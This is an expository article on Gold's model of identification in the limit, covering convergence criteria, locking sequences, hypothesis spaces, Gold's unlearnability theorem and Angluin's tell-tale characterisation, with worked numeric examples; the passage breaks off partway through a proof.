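# Identification in the Limit and Machine Learning: Convergence, Mind Changes and Monotonicity Constraints

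## Background: learning as an endless sequence of guesses

Identification in the limit is a mathematical model of learning from examples. E. Mark Gold set it out in a research memorandum for the RAND Corporation in 1964 and in a journal article in 1967. In the model, a learner receives examples of an unknown rule one at a time, without end, and guesses the rule after each example. It succeeds if its guesses eventually stop changing and the guess it settles on is correct, but nobody tells the learner when this has happened. Researchers have since used the model to study which collections of rules a learner can identify in this way, how often it has to revise its guess, and how much it can still learn when certain kinds of revision are forbidden.

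Gold's work was theoretical, but it was motivated partly by the question of how children learn to speak. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, quote his aim as a precise model of being "able to speak a language", which would let researchers study how to achieve that ability artificially. They trace the model's design to two facts about speakers. People cannot in general write down the rules of a language they speak, so the learner in the model has to work from examples. People also revise their assumptions about a language from time to time without ever knowing whether the current ones are complete and correct, so the learning process in the model has no final step.

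### An example with even numbers

Kötzing and Palenta (2014), in *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference*, introduce the model with a learner that receives even numbers. Suppose the unknown rule is either "positive multiples of 4" or "positive multiples of 2". The learner outputs "multiples of 4" as long as every number so far is divisible by 4. At the first number that is not, it switches permanently to "multiples of 2". If the numbers come in the order 4, 12, 8, 12, 20, 6, 2, 16, the learner outputs "multiples of 4" five times and switches at the 6.

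This policy works whichever rule is the true one. If the rule is "multiples of 4", the learner never switches and was right from the start. If the rule is "multiples of 2", a number such as 6 must eventually appear, because the sequence has to include every even number. Nobody can say in advance when this will happen, because the numbers may come in any order and may repeat. A million multiples of 4 can come first, and all that time the learner's guess is wrong even though it fits every example.

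Now take a learner that starts with "multiples of 2" and changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. If the true rule is "multiples of 4", positive examples will never change its guess, since every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2. A guess that covers the whole target and more is an overgeneralisation, and positive examples alone can never refute it. Much of the later theory is about how a learner can avoid or correct such guesses.

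### The terms of the model

Gold's vocabulary comes from the study of formal languages. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed, finite alphabet, and a *language* is any set of strings. Since one can number the strings, researchers often use whole numbers to represent them, so the set of multiples of 4 is also a language. The target language is the one that the examples come from and that the learner has to find.

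A *hypothesis* is a finite description of a language, such as a grammar that generates its strings, a program that recognises them, or a position in an agreed list. Different hypotheses can describe the same language. For example, "multiples of 2" and "numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" describe the same set. A *learner* is a procedure that takes the finite sequence of examples seen so far and returns a hypothesis. Unless stated otherwise, learners are computable, meaning that a computer program could carry out the procedure.

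The learner receives examples as either a text or an informant. A *text* for a language is an endless sequence that contains every string of the language and no others, in any order, with repetitions allowed. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, describes the requirement to include every string as a fairness condition, since the learner could not know that a string belonged to the language if the teacher never presented it. An *informant* is an endless sequence of all strings, each labelled as inside or outside the language. An informant for the multiples of 4 must eventually present the number 6 with the label "out", which refutes the guess "multiples of 2", so the learner in the example could begin with either guess.

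One more term is needed for the kind of collection that most of the theory is about. An *indexed family* is a numbered list of languages $L_0, L_1, L_2, \ldots$ for which one procedure $f$ decides whether any given string is in any given member:

$$f(j,s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in L_j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sets of positive multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on form an indexed family, because division can test whether a number belongs to any given set. The regular languages also form an indexed family. Each can be recognised by a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states. The context-free languages form a larger indexed family, whose grammars can also describe nested brackets. A learner can always check whether a candidate language from an indexed family fits the examples so far, but it may be unable to do this for other families.

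### Why only classes of languages are of interest

In Gold's model, identifying a single language, such as the set of even numbers, is trivial. A learner that ignores its input and outputs "multiples of 2" at every step is correct and has converged before the first example arrives. Kötzing and Palenta point out that the same trick works for every single language that has a description, however intricate. The learner does not need a method for finding that description.

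The task is nontrivial only when one learner must succeed on several languages and can use only the examples to work out which one it faces. Learnability in this theory is therefore a property of a *class* of languages. The class in the example above has two members, but a class can be infinite. One infinite class contains, for each $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, the set of positive multiples of $n$. A learner for this class can compute the greatest common divisor of the examples so far and guess the set of its positive multiples. Shafer illustrates Gold's model with a teacher who reveals 6, 18, 60, 14 and 1002 in turn. The greatest common divisors are then 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2, so the learner guesses "multiples of 6" for three steps and then switches to "multiples of 2".

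This learner succeeds on every set in the class. If the target is the set of multiples of $n$, every example is divisible by $n$, so the greatest common divisor is always at least $n$. Eventually $n$ itself must appear in the text, and from then on the greatest common divisor is exactly $n$ and the guess stays correct. The learner succeeds even with infinitely many candidates because its guesses grow toward the target and never include a number outside it.

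### The definition in symbols

Write $t$ for a text, $t[n]$ for its first $n$ examples, $M(t[n])$ for the hypothesis that learner $M$ outputs after reading them, and $L(h)$ for the language that hypothesis $h$ describes. The learner $M$ *identifies* a language $L$ *in the limit* if, for every text $t$ for $L$,

$$\exists n_0\ \forall n \geq n_0:\quad M(t[n]) = M(t[n_0]) \quad\text{and}\quad L(M(t[n_0])) = L.$$

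A learner identifies a language in the limit if, on every text for that language, its hypothesis is correct and never changes from some step $n_0$ onward. A class $\mathcal{C}$ is identifiable in the limit if a single learner identifies every language in it. For the sequence 4, 12, 8, 12, 20, 6, 2, 16, $n_0$ is 6, the step when the number 6 arrives.

The order of the quantifiers matters. A class $\mathcal{C}$ meets the condition if there is a learner $M$ such that for every $L$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every text $t$ for $L$ there is a step $n_0$ with the stated property. The learner comes before the language, so it cannot be chosen to suit the target. If each language could have its own learner, constant learners would satisfy the condition trivially. The step $n_0$ comes after the text, so it may depend on the order in which the examples arrive. If $n_0$ came before the text, it would be a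 single deadline for all presentations. Even the two-language class of the example cannot meet such a deadline, since the first 6 can always appear after it.

The definition also does not require the learner to recognise that it has converged. Sometimes the learner could, as when the only candidates are "multiples of 4" and "multiples of 2" and a 6 appears, which rules out the first. But if the target is the multiples of 4, no finite number of examples rules out the multiples of 2, so the learner can keep giving the right answer forever without being able to be certain of it. Zeugmann (2005), in *From Learning in the Limit to Stochastic Finite Learning*, notes that whether a learner has already converged is in general undecidable, and that this uncertainty may prevent many applications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes the same point with William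 James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the right answer.

### Why settling down is already generalisation

Zeugmann and Lange argue in *A Guided Tour Across the Boundaries of Learning Recursive Languages* that this counts as learning, even though the learner gets infinitely many examples and infinitely many attempts. On any text, the learner has read only finitely many examples when it stabilises, and the infinitely many that follow never change its hypothesis. The hypothesis it formed from a finite sample was therefore already correct about everything that came later. After the 6 in the running example, the learner has read five distinct numbers, and its hypothesis is correct about 1,000,002 and every other even number it has yet to meet.

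The argument applies only to infinite languages. Shafer shows that the class of all finite languages is identifiable by a learner that only lists the strings it has read. Every member of a finite language appears in the text after finitely many steps, and from then on the list is complete and doesn't change. The learner therefore meets Gold's definition without ever generalizing beyond its data. It would fail on an infinite language because its list would never stop growing.

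The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same contrast with an example about ravens. A bold ornithologist conjectures that all ravens are black after seeing the first black one, and drops the conjecture if a raven of another colour appears. A sceptical ornithologist asserts only what the observations entail. The bold method converges to the right answer whether or not all ravens are black. If they are all black, the sceptical method never reaches that answer, because no finite number of birds entails the generalisation. More generally, a method that asserts only what the evidence entails cannot converge to a truth that goes beyond the evidence. This argument does not assume that nature is uniform, since it allows that the next raven may be white.

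### How the model differs from PAC learning

Most readers who know some learning theory will know a different model, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which data are drawn at random and the learner must finish. Leslie Valiant (1984) proposed it in *A Theory of the Learnable*, where he asked which classes of concepts a machine can learn in a reasonable, meaning polynomial, number of steps.

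| | Identification in the limit | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | An endless text or informant, in any order, including the least helpful | A finite random sample of labelled examples from an unknown probability distribution |
| Success criterion | From some step on, one unchanging and exactly correct hypothesis | With high probability, an approximately correct hypothesis |
| Error allowed | Finitely many wrong guesses, then none | A small error rate under the distribution behind the sample, and a small chance of exceeding it |
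| Bound on data | None | A sample size that grows only polynomially as the accuracy and confidence requirements tighten |

The same guess can be acceptable in PAC learning and wrong in Gold's model. Suppose the target is the even numbers and the distribution gives only 1% of its probability to even numbers that are not multiples of 4. Then the guess "multiples of 4" has an error rate of 1%, which may well be acceptable in PAC learning. In Gold's model, a learner that settles on this guess has failed.

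Probability also lets a learner draw conclusions from missing examples. If examples were independent random draws from the even numbers, and half of the probability lay on numbers not divisible by 4, a run of twenty multiples of 4 would have a chance of about one in a million, so it would make the guess "multiples of 2" very doubtful. In a text, the same run would not count against that guess, because the order of examples is arbitrary. Shafer considers this a defect in Gold's model. Children who say "goed" eventually stop, with little correction from adults, and Shafer thinks this is probably partly because they rarely hear the form.

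Another drawback of Gold's model is the amount of data it can require. Zeugmann observes that the worst-case time to convergence is unbounded for any non-trivial class, since a text may begin with any number of uninformative repetitions. In return, the learner identifies the target exactly, and this guarantee requires no assumption about where the examples come from. Some classes can also be learned in Gold's model but not in the PAC model, and Zeugmann gives the pattern languages as an example.

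### Early history

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published on related questions in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Putnam and Gold as the founders of the non-statistical tradition in learning theory. In his 1967 article, Gold proved a result that was discouraging for the field. No class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language is identifiable from text. The regular languages form such a class, as does every larger class that includes them.

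Zeugmann reports in *Inductive Inference and Language Learning* that many researchers concluded that no interesting class could be learned from text, and that research on the subject went through "almost one decade of decline". Some of the other research Gold had started did not decline. Lange and colleagues recall that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin obtained positive results for finite automata from complete sets of labelled examples, and that a separate line of work on learning computable functions grew out of Gold's papers.

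Two papers published by Dana Angluin in 1980 changed the outlook for learning from text. One proved that the class of all pattern languages is identifiable from text. A pattern is a string of constants and variables, such as $0x_0 1 x_1 x_0$, and its language consists of all strings obtained by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same string wherever that variable recurs. For example, replacing $x_0$ with 10 and $x_1$ with 01 gives 01010110. The other paper characterised exactly which indexed families are identifiable from text, using a finite "tell-tale" subset of each language. From the early 1990s, researchers studied restrictions on how a learner may revise its hypotheses, including the monotonicity constraints.

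Recent authors still describe Gold's results in strong terms. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) states that "essentially any interesting collection" containing an infinite language cannot be identified. This is too strong unless "interesting" means roughly "as rich as the regular languages", because the multiples of $n$ and the pattern languages are interesting in the ordinary sense and can be identified. In *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) say that the impossibility results turned mainstream learning theory towards probability, sample sizes and efficiency, and so towards PAC learning. This can be only part of the explanation, because Valiant's paper came four years after Angluin had shown how much could be learned from text, and it opens with a concern about the number of steps a learner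 needs. Flammarion and colleagues date the current revival of Gold's setting to 2024, when Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept the endless text but changed the goal from identifying a language to generating new strings from it.

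## Choosing what counts as having converged

Gold's definition requires the hypothesis to become correct and its wording to stop changing. An analyst can tighten the definition by also requiring the learner to signal when it has finished, or loosen it by letting the learner reword a correct hypothesis forever. This choice affects which classes are learnable, so it has to be made before asking whether a particular class is learnable.

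### Four criteria, from strictest to most lenient

Let $h_n = M(t[n])$ be the learner's hypothesis after $n$ examples of a text $t$ for the language $L$, and let "?" mark a step at which the learner makes no guess. Belanger, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learnability and Positive Equivalence Relations*, define the criteria side by side. In the present notation they are:

| Criterion | Condition for success on $t$ |
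|---|---|
| Finite identification | $\exists n_0$: $h_n = {?}$ for all $n < n_0$, $h_n = h_{n_0}$ for all $n \geq n_0$, and $L(h_{n_0}) = L$ |
| Identification in the limit | $\exists n_0\ \forall n \geq n_0$: $h_n = h_{n_0}$ and $L(h_{n_0}) = L$ |
| Vacillatory learning | $\exists n_0\ \forall n \geq n_0$: $L(h_n) = L$, and the set $\{h_n : n \geq 1\}$ is finite |
| Behaviourally correct learning | $\exists n_0\ \forall n \geq n_0$: $L(h_n) = L$ |

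A finite learner makes one guess and never replaces it, so it has no mind changes. A vacillatory learner may switch forever among finitely many correct descriptions, while a behaviourally correct learner may produce a new correct description at every step. Identification in the limit is also called *explanatory learning* because the learner ends up providing an explanation of the language (Doskoč and Kötzing, 2020, *Mapping Monotonic Restrictions in Inductive Inference*).

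The text 4, 12, 8, 12, 20, 6, 2, 16, … for the even numbers shows how the criteria differ. Let A be "multiples of 4", B "multiples of 2" and C "numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8". Let $D_n$ be "numbers whose product with $n$ is a multiple of $2n$", which is a different description of the even numbers for each $n$. Suppose the learner guesses A for the first five examples and switches to a correct hypothesis when it sees the 6. Whether it succeeds under a given criterion then depends on its later guesses.

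| Hypotheses | Finite | In the limit | Vacillatory | Behaviourally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B, … | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A, A, A, A, A, B, C, B, C, … | no | no | yes | yes |
| A, A, A, A, A, $D_6$, $D_7$, $D_8$, $D_9$, … | no | no | no | yes |

To satisfy the finite criterion on this text, the learner would have to output "?" five times and then B forever. That would not make the class finitely identifiable, because if the target were the multiples of 4, 6 would never appear and this learner would output "?" forever.

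By definition, a learner that meets one of these criteria also meets every more lenient one. Belanger and colleagues report that each more lenient criterion also makes new classes learnable, at least for families in which a program can list the members of each language. Such a program eventually prints every member but may never establish that a given string is not in the language.

### What a finite learner knows

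A finite learner's guess is final, so its user can act on it at once. However, a finite learner cannot learn a class in which one language is a proper subset of another. Suppose $L$ is a proper subset of $L'$ and the learner receives a text for $L$. After finitely many examples, it guesses $L$. Those examples also belong to $L'$, so they could be the start of a text for $L'$. On that text the learner would also guess $L$, and it could not correct the error.

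Some classes meet the finite criterion easily. If the target is either the multiples of 4 or the multiples of 6, the learner can wait for a number that is not a multiple of 12, which every text must contain. If that number is 8, for example, the target is the multiples of 4, and if it is 18, the target is the multiples of 6.

Zeugmann and Lange report that the pattern languages are finitely identifiable from labelled examples (an informant), but only identifiable in the limit from text. Each variable in a pattern stands for at least one symbol, so the shortest strings in the language are as long as the pattern itself. Once the informant has labelled every string up to the shortest length found in the language, the learner has all the shortest strings, and these determine the language.

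If a class is not finitely identifiable, no learner can reliably detect when it has converged. Suppose a learner had a test that, on every text for every language in the class, eventually confirmed that the current hypothesis was correct and never confirmed a wrong one. Withholding all guesses until the test succeeded would then give a finite learner for the class. This argument rules out a test that works for the whole class, but it may still be possible to be certain of convergence on a particular text.

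### The locking-sequence lemma

Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 that a learner's convergence always depends on a finite amount of evidence, even though the learner may not detect that it has converged. The notation $\sigma\tau$ means the finite sequence $\sigma$ followed by the finite sequence $\tau$.

**Lemma.** If $M$ identifies a non-empty language $L$ in the limit from text, then there is a finite sequence $\sigma$ of strings from $L$ such that $L(M(\sigma)) = L$ and $M(\sigma\tau) = M(\sigma)$ for every finite sequence $\tau$ of strings from $L$.

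Such a $\sigma$ is a *locking sequence* for $M$ on $L$. A sequence that meets the second condition, whether or not the hypothesis is correct, is a *stabilising sequence*.

**Proof.** Suppose $M$ has no stabilising sequence on $L$. Let $w_0, w_1, w_2, \ldots$ list all strings of $L$, with repetitions if $L$ is finite, and let $\sigma_0 = (w_0)$. Since $\sigma_0$ is not stabilising, some sequence $\tau_0$ of strings from $L$ makes the learner change its hypothesis, so $M(\sigma_0\tau_0) \neq M(\sigma_0)$. Appending $\tau_0$ and then $w_1$ to $\sigma_0$ gives $\sigma_1$. This is not stabilising either, so some $\tau_1$ forces another change. Appending $\tau_1$ and then $w_2$ to $\sigma_1$ gives $\sigma_2$, and the construction continues in the same way.

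The endless sequence that results contains every $w_i$ and nothing outside $L$, so it is a text for $L$. The learner changes its hypothesis on it infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that $M$ identifies $L$. So a stabilising sequence $\sigma$ exists. Now let any text for $L$ follow $\sigma$. The combined sequence is again a text for $L$, and on it the learner outputs $M(\sigma)$ forever. Since $M$ identifies $L$, that hypothesis must be correct. ∎

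For example, if a learner guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, the sequence 6, 14 locks it onto the even numbers. The divisor is then 2, although 2 itself has not appeared, and further even numbers cannot change it. The proof does not assume that $M$ is computable, so the lemma also holds for noncomputable learners.

The lemma guarantees that a locking sequence exists, but, as Kötzing and Palenta point out, a given text need not begin with one. For example, a learner might output B, "multiples of 2", until the number 2 appears twice in a row, and C, "numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8", from then on. Both hypotheses describe the even numbers and the learner switches at most once, so it identifies that set. On a text in which 2 never appears twice in a row, it outputs B forever, but two consecutive 2s would change its hypothesis at any point, so no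 initial segment of the text is a locking sequence. Kötzing and Palenta credit Mark Fulk with showing that any learner can be replaced by one that identifies the same languages and reaches a locking sequence on every text for them.

No finite search can confirm that a sequence is locking, because there are infinitely many continuations to try, although a single continuation that changes the hypothesis is enough to refute it. Lange and colleagues describe a procedure that extends the candidate sequence whenever it finds such a continuation. For any chosen member of an indexed family that the learner identifies, the procedure eventually reaches a locking sequence and keeps it, but like the learner, it gives no signal when this has happened.

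### Why an unchanged hypothesis is not evidence of a correct one

A learner's hypothesis may stay the same for a long time only because the learner has not yet seen the informative examples. The usual error in applying the model is to conclude from this stability that the hypothesis is probably right.

Even permanent stability would not show that a sequence is locking. For the learner that starts with "multiples of 2" and waits for a contradiction, every sequence of multiples of 4 is stabilising, but none is locking for the language of multiples of 4. The last step of the lemma's proof turns a stabilising sequence into a locking one only by assuming that the learner identifies $L$. That assumption needs a proof about the learner and cannot be established by observing its output.

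The proof covers only the languages in the class. If the original learner, which chooses between the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 2, receives a text for the multiples of 6, it switches to "multiples of 2" at the first number not divisible by 4 and stays there. This hypothesis is wrong, although it fits all the data.

One could try to design learners that converge only when the target is in the class, or at least learners that always converge, so that convergence does not falsely suggest that the target is in the class. Belanger and colleagues study the second option, which they call *confident learning*. A confident learner must identify every language in the class and also converge to some hypothesis on every other text. Some classes that can be identified in the limit have no confident learner. One example is the class of sets $\{0\}, \{0,1\}, \{0,1,2\}, \ldots$, which a learner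 can identify in the limit by guessing all numbers up to the largest one seen. For a confident learner, the construction in the proof of the lemma, with all numbers allowed as data, yields a finite sequence after which no further data change its hypothesis. Infinitely many sets in the class contain everything in that sequence, and the hypothesis is correct for at most one of them.

### When rewording a correct hypothesis adds power

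A learner with infinitely many correct descriptions to choose from can fail to settle on one because it may be unable to tell whether two descriptions are equivalent. A simplified version of a class that Belanger and colleagues construct illustrates this problem.

Let $F_n$ be the set of all natural numbers except $n$, and let $W_n$ be the set of inputs on which the $n$-th computer program halts. The class contains every $F_n$. If $W_n$ is finite, it also contains the finite sets

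$$B_{n,m} = \{0, 1, \ldots, m-1\} \setminus \{n\} \quad\text{for } n+2 \leq m \leq |W_n|.$$

One behaviourally correct learner for this class takes $n$ to be the smallest number missing from the data and $m$ the next smallest, and runs the $n$-th program on more and more inputs to see which halt. If it has found fewer than $m$ elements of $W_n$, it guesses $F_n$. Otherwise it outputs a program that lists $B_{n,m}$ and continues the search for elements of $W_n$. If that program finds a new element, it goes on to list the rest of $F_n$.

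- If the target is $B_{n,m}$, the learner eventually has all of $W_n$. No new element can turn up, so the hedging program lists exactly $B_{n,m}$.
- If the target is $F_n$ and $W_n$ is infinite, a new element always turns up, so every hedging program lists $F_n$. Their wording keeps changing, because each one starts from a different point in the search.
- If the target is $F_n$ and $W_n$ is finite, $m$ eventually exceeds the size of $W_n$, and the learner guesses $F_n$ directly.

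No computable learner can identify the class in the limit. If one could, it would have a locking sequence for each $F_n$. Let $d_n$ be the larger of $n+1$ and the largest number in that sequence. When $W_n$ is finite, it has at most $d_n$ elements. If it had more, the whole locking sequence would lie inside $B_{n,|W_n|}$, and the learner would stay on $F_n$ while reading a text for that finite set. So $W_n$ is finite exactly when it has at most $d_n$ elements. Anyone who could solve the halting problem could find the locking sequence and check this. But deciding whether $W_n$ is finite is strictly harder than the halting problem, so the supposed learner does not exist.

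Vacillatory learning lies between the two criteria and has levels of its own. Case proved in *The Power of Vacillation in Language Learning* that learners allowed to alternate among up to $n+1$ correct grammars in the limit can learn some classes that learners limited to $n$ cannot, even if each of the $n$ grammars may contain finitely many mistakes. According to *Convergence to Nearly Minimal Size Grammars by Vacillating Learning Machines*, Case also argued that people might plausibly alternate between a few equivalent grammars. This is less plausible for large $n$, because only finitely many grammars are short, so a large enough collection must include a long one.

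Some of these levels merge when the learner also receives negative examples. *Learning from Informants* (2018) explains that, with an informant, a learner allowed to alternate among finitely many correct hypotheses can learn no more than under identification in the limit, although allowing infinitely many still adds power. According to *Behaviorally Correct Learning from Informants* (2025), behaviourally correct learning from informants is the least studied of the four combinations of data and criterion.

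### What happens to the advantage for indexed families

The hedging program works because nobody can decide in general which numbers it will list. If the learner must choose its hypotheses from an indexed family, where membership is decidable, behaviourally correct learning has no advantage over identification in the limit. Lange and colleagues prove this by converting any behaviourally correct learner $M$ of this kind into a learner $M'$ that identifies the same class in the limit.

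At step $n$, $M'$ compares its previous hypothesis with $M$'s current one on the first $n$ strings of a fixed list. It keeps its own hypothesis if the two agree on all of those strings and its own fits the data so far. Otherwise it adopts $M$'s hypothesis. From some step on, $M$ is always correct. If the hypothesis of $M'$ is also correct at that step, the two always agree from then on, and $M'$ never changes again. If it is wrong, it disagrees with the target on some string in the list. After finitely many steps the comparison includes that string, so $M'$ adopts a correct hypothesis and keeps it. The conversion turns the alternating sequence B, C, B, C into B forever.

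The result depends on which hypotheses the learner may output, as well as on the target languages. Lange and colleagues also report that when the learner may output arbitrary listing programs, some indexed families are behaviourally correctly learnable but not identifiable in the limit. For these families, an analyst who needs hypotheses that can decide membership gains nothing from the more lenient behaviourally correct criterion.

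The conversion also requires every hypothesis, including the early wrong ones, to decide membership for every string. An indexed family guarantees this. For arbitrary classes, a program meant to decide membership may run forever on some string, and the comparison would then never finish. *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses* (2020) shows that when hypotheses are decision programs, behaviourally correct learners are again more powerful than explanatory ones.

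### Choosing the hypothesis space

The list from which a learner takes its hypotheses is its *hypothesis space*. For an indexed family $L_0, L_1, L_2, \ldots$, Zeugmann and Lange distinguish three options:

- An *exact* space is the family itself, in its given order, so that the output $j$ means $L_j$.
- A *class-preserving* space contains the same languages, but possibly in another order, with other repetitions or under other descriptions.
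- A *class-comprising* space contains every language of the family and possibly others.

A user who has specified a family of languages will often want answers in terms of that family, which requires an exact hypothesis space. Berger, Böther and colleagues (2020), in *Maps for Learning Indexable Classes*, instead let the learner choose any indexed hypothesis space that contains the target languages.

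For identification in the limit, the choice does not affect which families are learnable, because a translator can convert the hypotheses gradually. Given a hypothesis $h$ from a larger space, the translator outputs the first $L_i$ that agrees with $h$ on the first $n$ strings, with $n$ increasing at every step. Once the learner settles on a correct $h$, the translation eventually settles on the first index of the family member that $h$ describes.

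A particular method can still depend on the order of the list. The simplest method is *identification by enumeration*, which always guesses the first listed language that fits the data. If "multiples of 2" is listed before "multiples of 4", the method never guesses the second language, and reversing the list fixes this.

The space can decide learnability itself once there are restrictions on revision. Zeugmann and Lange give an example for learners whose hypotheses may only shrink, so that each new hypothesis is a subset of the one before. For every $k$, the family contains the infinite language

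$$I_k = \{a^{k+1}\} \cup \{b, b^2, b^3, \ldots\},$$

where $b^m$ is the string of $m$ letters $b$. If the $k$-th program halts on input $k$ after $x$ steps, the family also contains the finite languages

$$E_{k,j} = \{a^{k+1}\} \cup \{b, b^2, \ldots, b^x\} \cup \{c^j\} \quad\text{for every } j \geq x.$$

No language in this family is a subset of another, so a shrinking learner with an exact or class-preserving space can never change to a different language, and its first guess has to be right. Given the text $a^{k+1}, b, b^2, b^3, \ldots$, the learner must first guess $I_k$, after seeing strings up to some $b^z$. If the $k$-th program halted after more than $z$ steps, the same data would also begin a text for one of the finite languages $E_{k,j}$, and the learner would fail on it. We could therefore decide whether the program ever halts by running it for $z$ steps, which is impossible because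 the halting problem is undecidable.

A class-comprising space removes the obstacle if it also contains, for each $k$, the union $U_k$ of all the languages in the family that contain $a^{k+1}$. Membership in $U_k$ is decidable, because running the $k$-th program for $j$ steps determines whether $c^j$ belongs to it. The learner guesses $U_k$ as soon as it sees $a^{k+1}$, without first having to find out whether the program halts. If the program never halts, $U_k$ equals $I_k$ and the guess is already correct. If the program halts after $x$ steps, the text must eventually contain either some $c^j$, in which case the learner shrinks its guess to $E_{k,j}$, or a string of more than $x$ letters $b$, in which case it shrinks its guess to $I_k$.

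The learner uses the added languages only as intermediate hypotheses. If the enlarged list were itself the family to learn, a shrinking learner restricted to that family's languages would fail. Zeugmann and Lange prove that this happens whenever a family needs a class-comprising space for learning by shrinking. The languages in any space that makes such learning possible form a family that cannot itself be learned by shrinking with hypotheses drawn only from that family.

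## Testing whether a class of languages can be identified

Testing a class starts with whether the learner will receive labelled examples. If it will, from what is called an informant, every indexed family is identifiable in the limit, and one simple method works for all of them. Many families are not identifiable from a text, which gives only positive examples, so the analyst has to examine which languages in the class are subsets of others.

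### With labelled examples, guess the first language that fits

The learner uses identification by enumeration, described in the previous section. It outputs the index of the first listed language that fits the labelled examples, meaning the language contains every string labelled "in" and no string labelled "out". The search always ends because the target language is on the list and fits the examples.

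Let $j$ be the first position at which the target appears in the list. Each earlier language differs from the target on at least one string. The informant must eventually present that string with its label, and from then on that language fails the check. After finitely many steps, all the earlier languages have failed, and the learner outputs $j$ forever.

The same argument shows that the learner makes at most $j$ mind changes. A language that has failed once never passes again, because the learner only gains data. The guesses therefore only move forward through the list and never go past position $j$, counting from 0.

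For example, suppose positions 0 to 3 of the list hold the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and of 4, in that order. The target is the multiples of 4, and the informant begins with 8 (in), 3 (out) and 6 (out). The learner guesses the multiples of 1, then of 2, then of 4. It skips the multiples of 3 because 8 is not one of them, so it makes two mind changes, one fewer than the bound of three.

This covers the regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages, which all form indexed families. Zeugmann and Lange add that the method never abandons a correct guess, and that Gold proved no other learner is uniformly faster, measured by the number of examples before the final guess.

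### Gold's theorem: some simple families defeat every learner

A text contains only strings that are in the language, so no example can rule out a guess that is too large, and enumeration can get stuck on one. A cleverer method can sometimes avoid this problem, but Gold proved that for some families of languages no method can.

Zeugmann and Lange illustrate his theorem with a very small family. Write $a^j$ for the string of $j$ letters $a$. The family consists of one infinite language and all its initial segments:

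$$L_0 = \{a, a^2, a^3, \ldots\}, \qquad L_j = \{a, a^2, \ldots, a^j\} \quad\text{for } j \geq 1.$$

Suppose a learner $M$ identified every language in this family. The following stages build a text on which it fails.

1. Present $a$ again and again. If this continued forever, it would be a text for $L_1$, so $M$ must at some point output a hypothesis for $L_1$. Stop there.
2. Present $aa$ again and again. The whole sequence, continued in this way forever, would be a text for $L_2$, so $M$ must at some point output a hypothesis for $L_2$. Stop there.
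3. Do the same with $aaa$, then with $aaaa$, and so on without end.

The finished sequence contains every $a^j$ and nothing else, so it is a text for $L_0$. On this text $M$ outputs a hypothesis for $L_1$, later one for $L_2$, later one for $L_3$, and so on. It changes its mind infinitely often, so it does not identify $L_0$. Infinitely many of its hypotheses are wrong, so the argument also rules out behaviourally correct learning. The argument does not require $M$ to be computable.

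A learner that only lists the strings it has seen never settles on $L_0$. A learner that guesses $L_0$ once it has seen ten different strings gets $L_0$ right, but it also guesses $L_0$ when the target is $L_{10}$ or $L_{500}$, and no later example corrects it. With a higher threshold, the learner still fails for larger $j$.

Gold's general theorem shows that no learner can identify a class from text if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Shafer gives a short proof with locking sequences. A learner that identified the class would have a locking sequence for the infinite language. The strings in that sequence form a finite language, which also belongs to the class. The locking sequence followed by endless repetitions of its first string is a text for the finite language, but the learner keeps guessing the infinite one.

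Zeugmann and Lange report that the theorem still holds when the learner has to succeed only on texts that a computer program could produce, so uncomputable orders of presentation are not the only source of the difficulty.

The example also shows that the union of two identifiable classes can be unidentifiable. The languages $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$ form an identifiable class, and so does $L_0$ on its own. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* contrasts this with statistical binary classification, where the union of finitely many learnable classes is always learnable. Showing that each part of a class is identifiable from text therefore does not prove that the whole class is.

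### Angluin's tell-tale condition

Angluin's 1980 characterisation of the families that are identifiable from text rests on the idea of a tell-tale. For a language $L$ in a class $\mathcal{C}$, a *tell-tale* is a finite set $T \subseteq L$ such that

$$\text{no } L' \in \mathcal{C} \text{ satisfies } T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

No proper subset of $L$ in the class contains all of $T$. Once all the strings of $T$ have appeared in the text, the learner can therefore guess $L$ without the risk that the target is one of these smaller languages.

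In the class of all sets of positive multiples, $\{6\}$ is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the languages in the class that are proper subsets of the multiples of 6, such as the multiples of 12, do not contain 6. The set $\{12\}$ is not a tell-tale, because the multiples of 12 do contain 12. A learner that sees 6 may guess "multiples of 6" when the target is the multiples of 3, but the number 3 will eventually appear and rule out that guess.

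In Gold's example, $L_0$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of strings from $L_0$ has a longest member $a^j$ and is therefore contained in $L_j$.

A class can be unidentifiable even if it contains no finite languages, although Zeugmann and Lange attribute the negative result mainly to the need to handle finite and infinite languages together. Shafer shows that the sets $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{i\}$, each missing one number, form an identifiable class. The learner guesses that the missing number is the smallest one not yet seen. Adding $\mathbb{N}$ to the class makes identification impossible, because any finite set of numbers also lies in some $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{i\}$ and so cannot be a tell-tale for $\mathbb{N}$.

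**Theorem (Angluin).** An indexed family $L_0, L_1, L_2, \ldots$ is identifiable in the limit from text if and only if there is a procedure that, for every $j$, prints the strings of a finite tell-tale $T_j$ for $L_j$.

The procedure does not have to signal that it has printed the last string. It may keep running forever in silence.

If a learner $M$ identifies the family, we can use it to print a tell-tale for each language $L_j$. The procedure follows the construction in the proof of the locking-sequence lemma. It repeatedly searches for a continuation that changes $M$'s hypothesis, and prints every string that enters the sequence.

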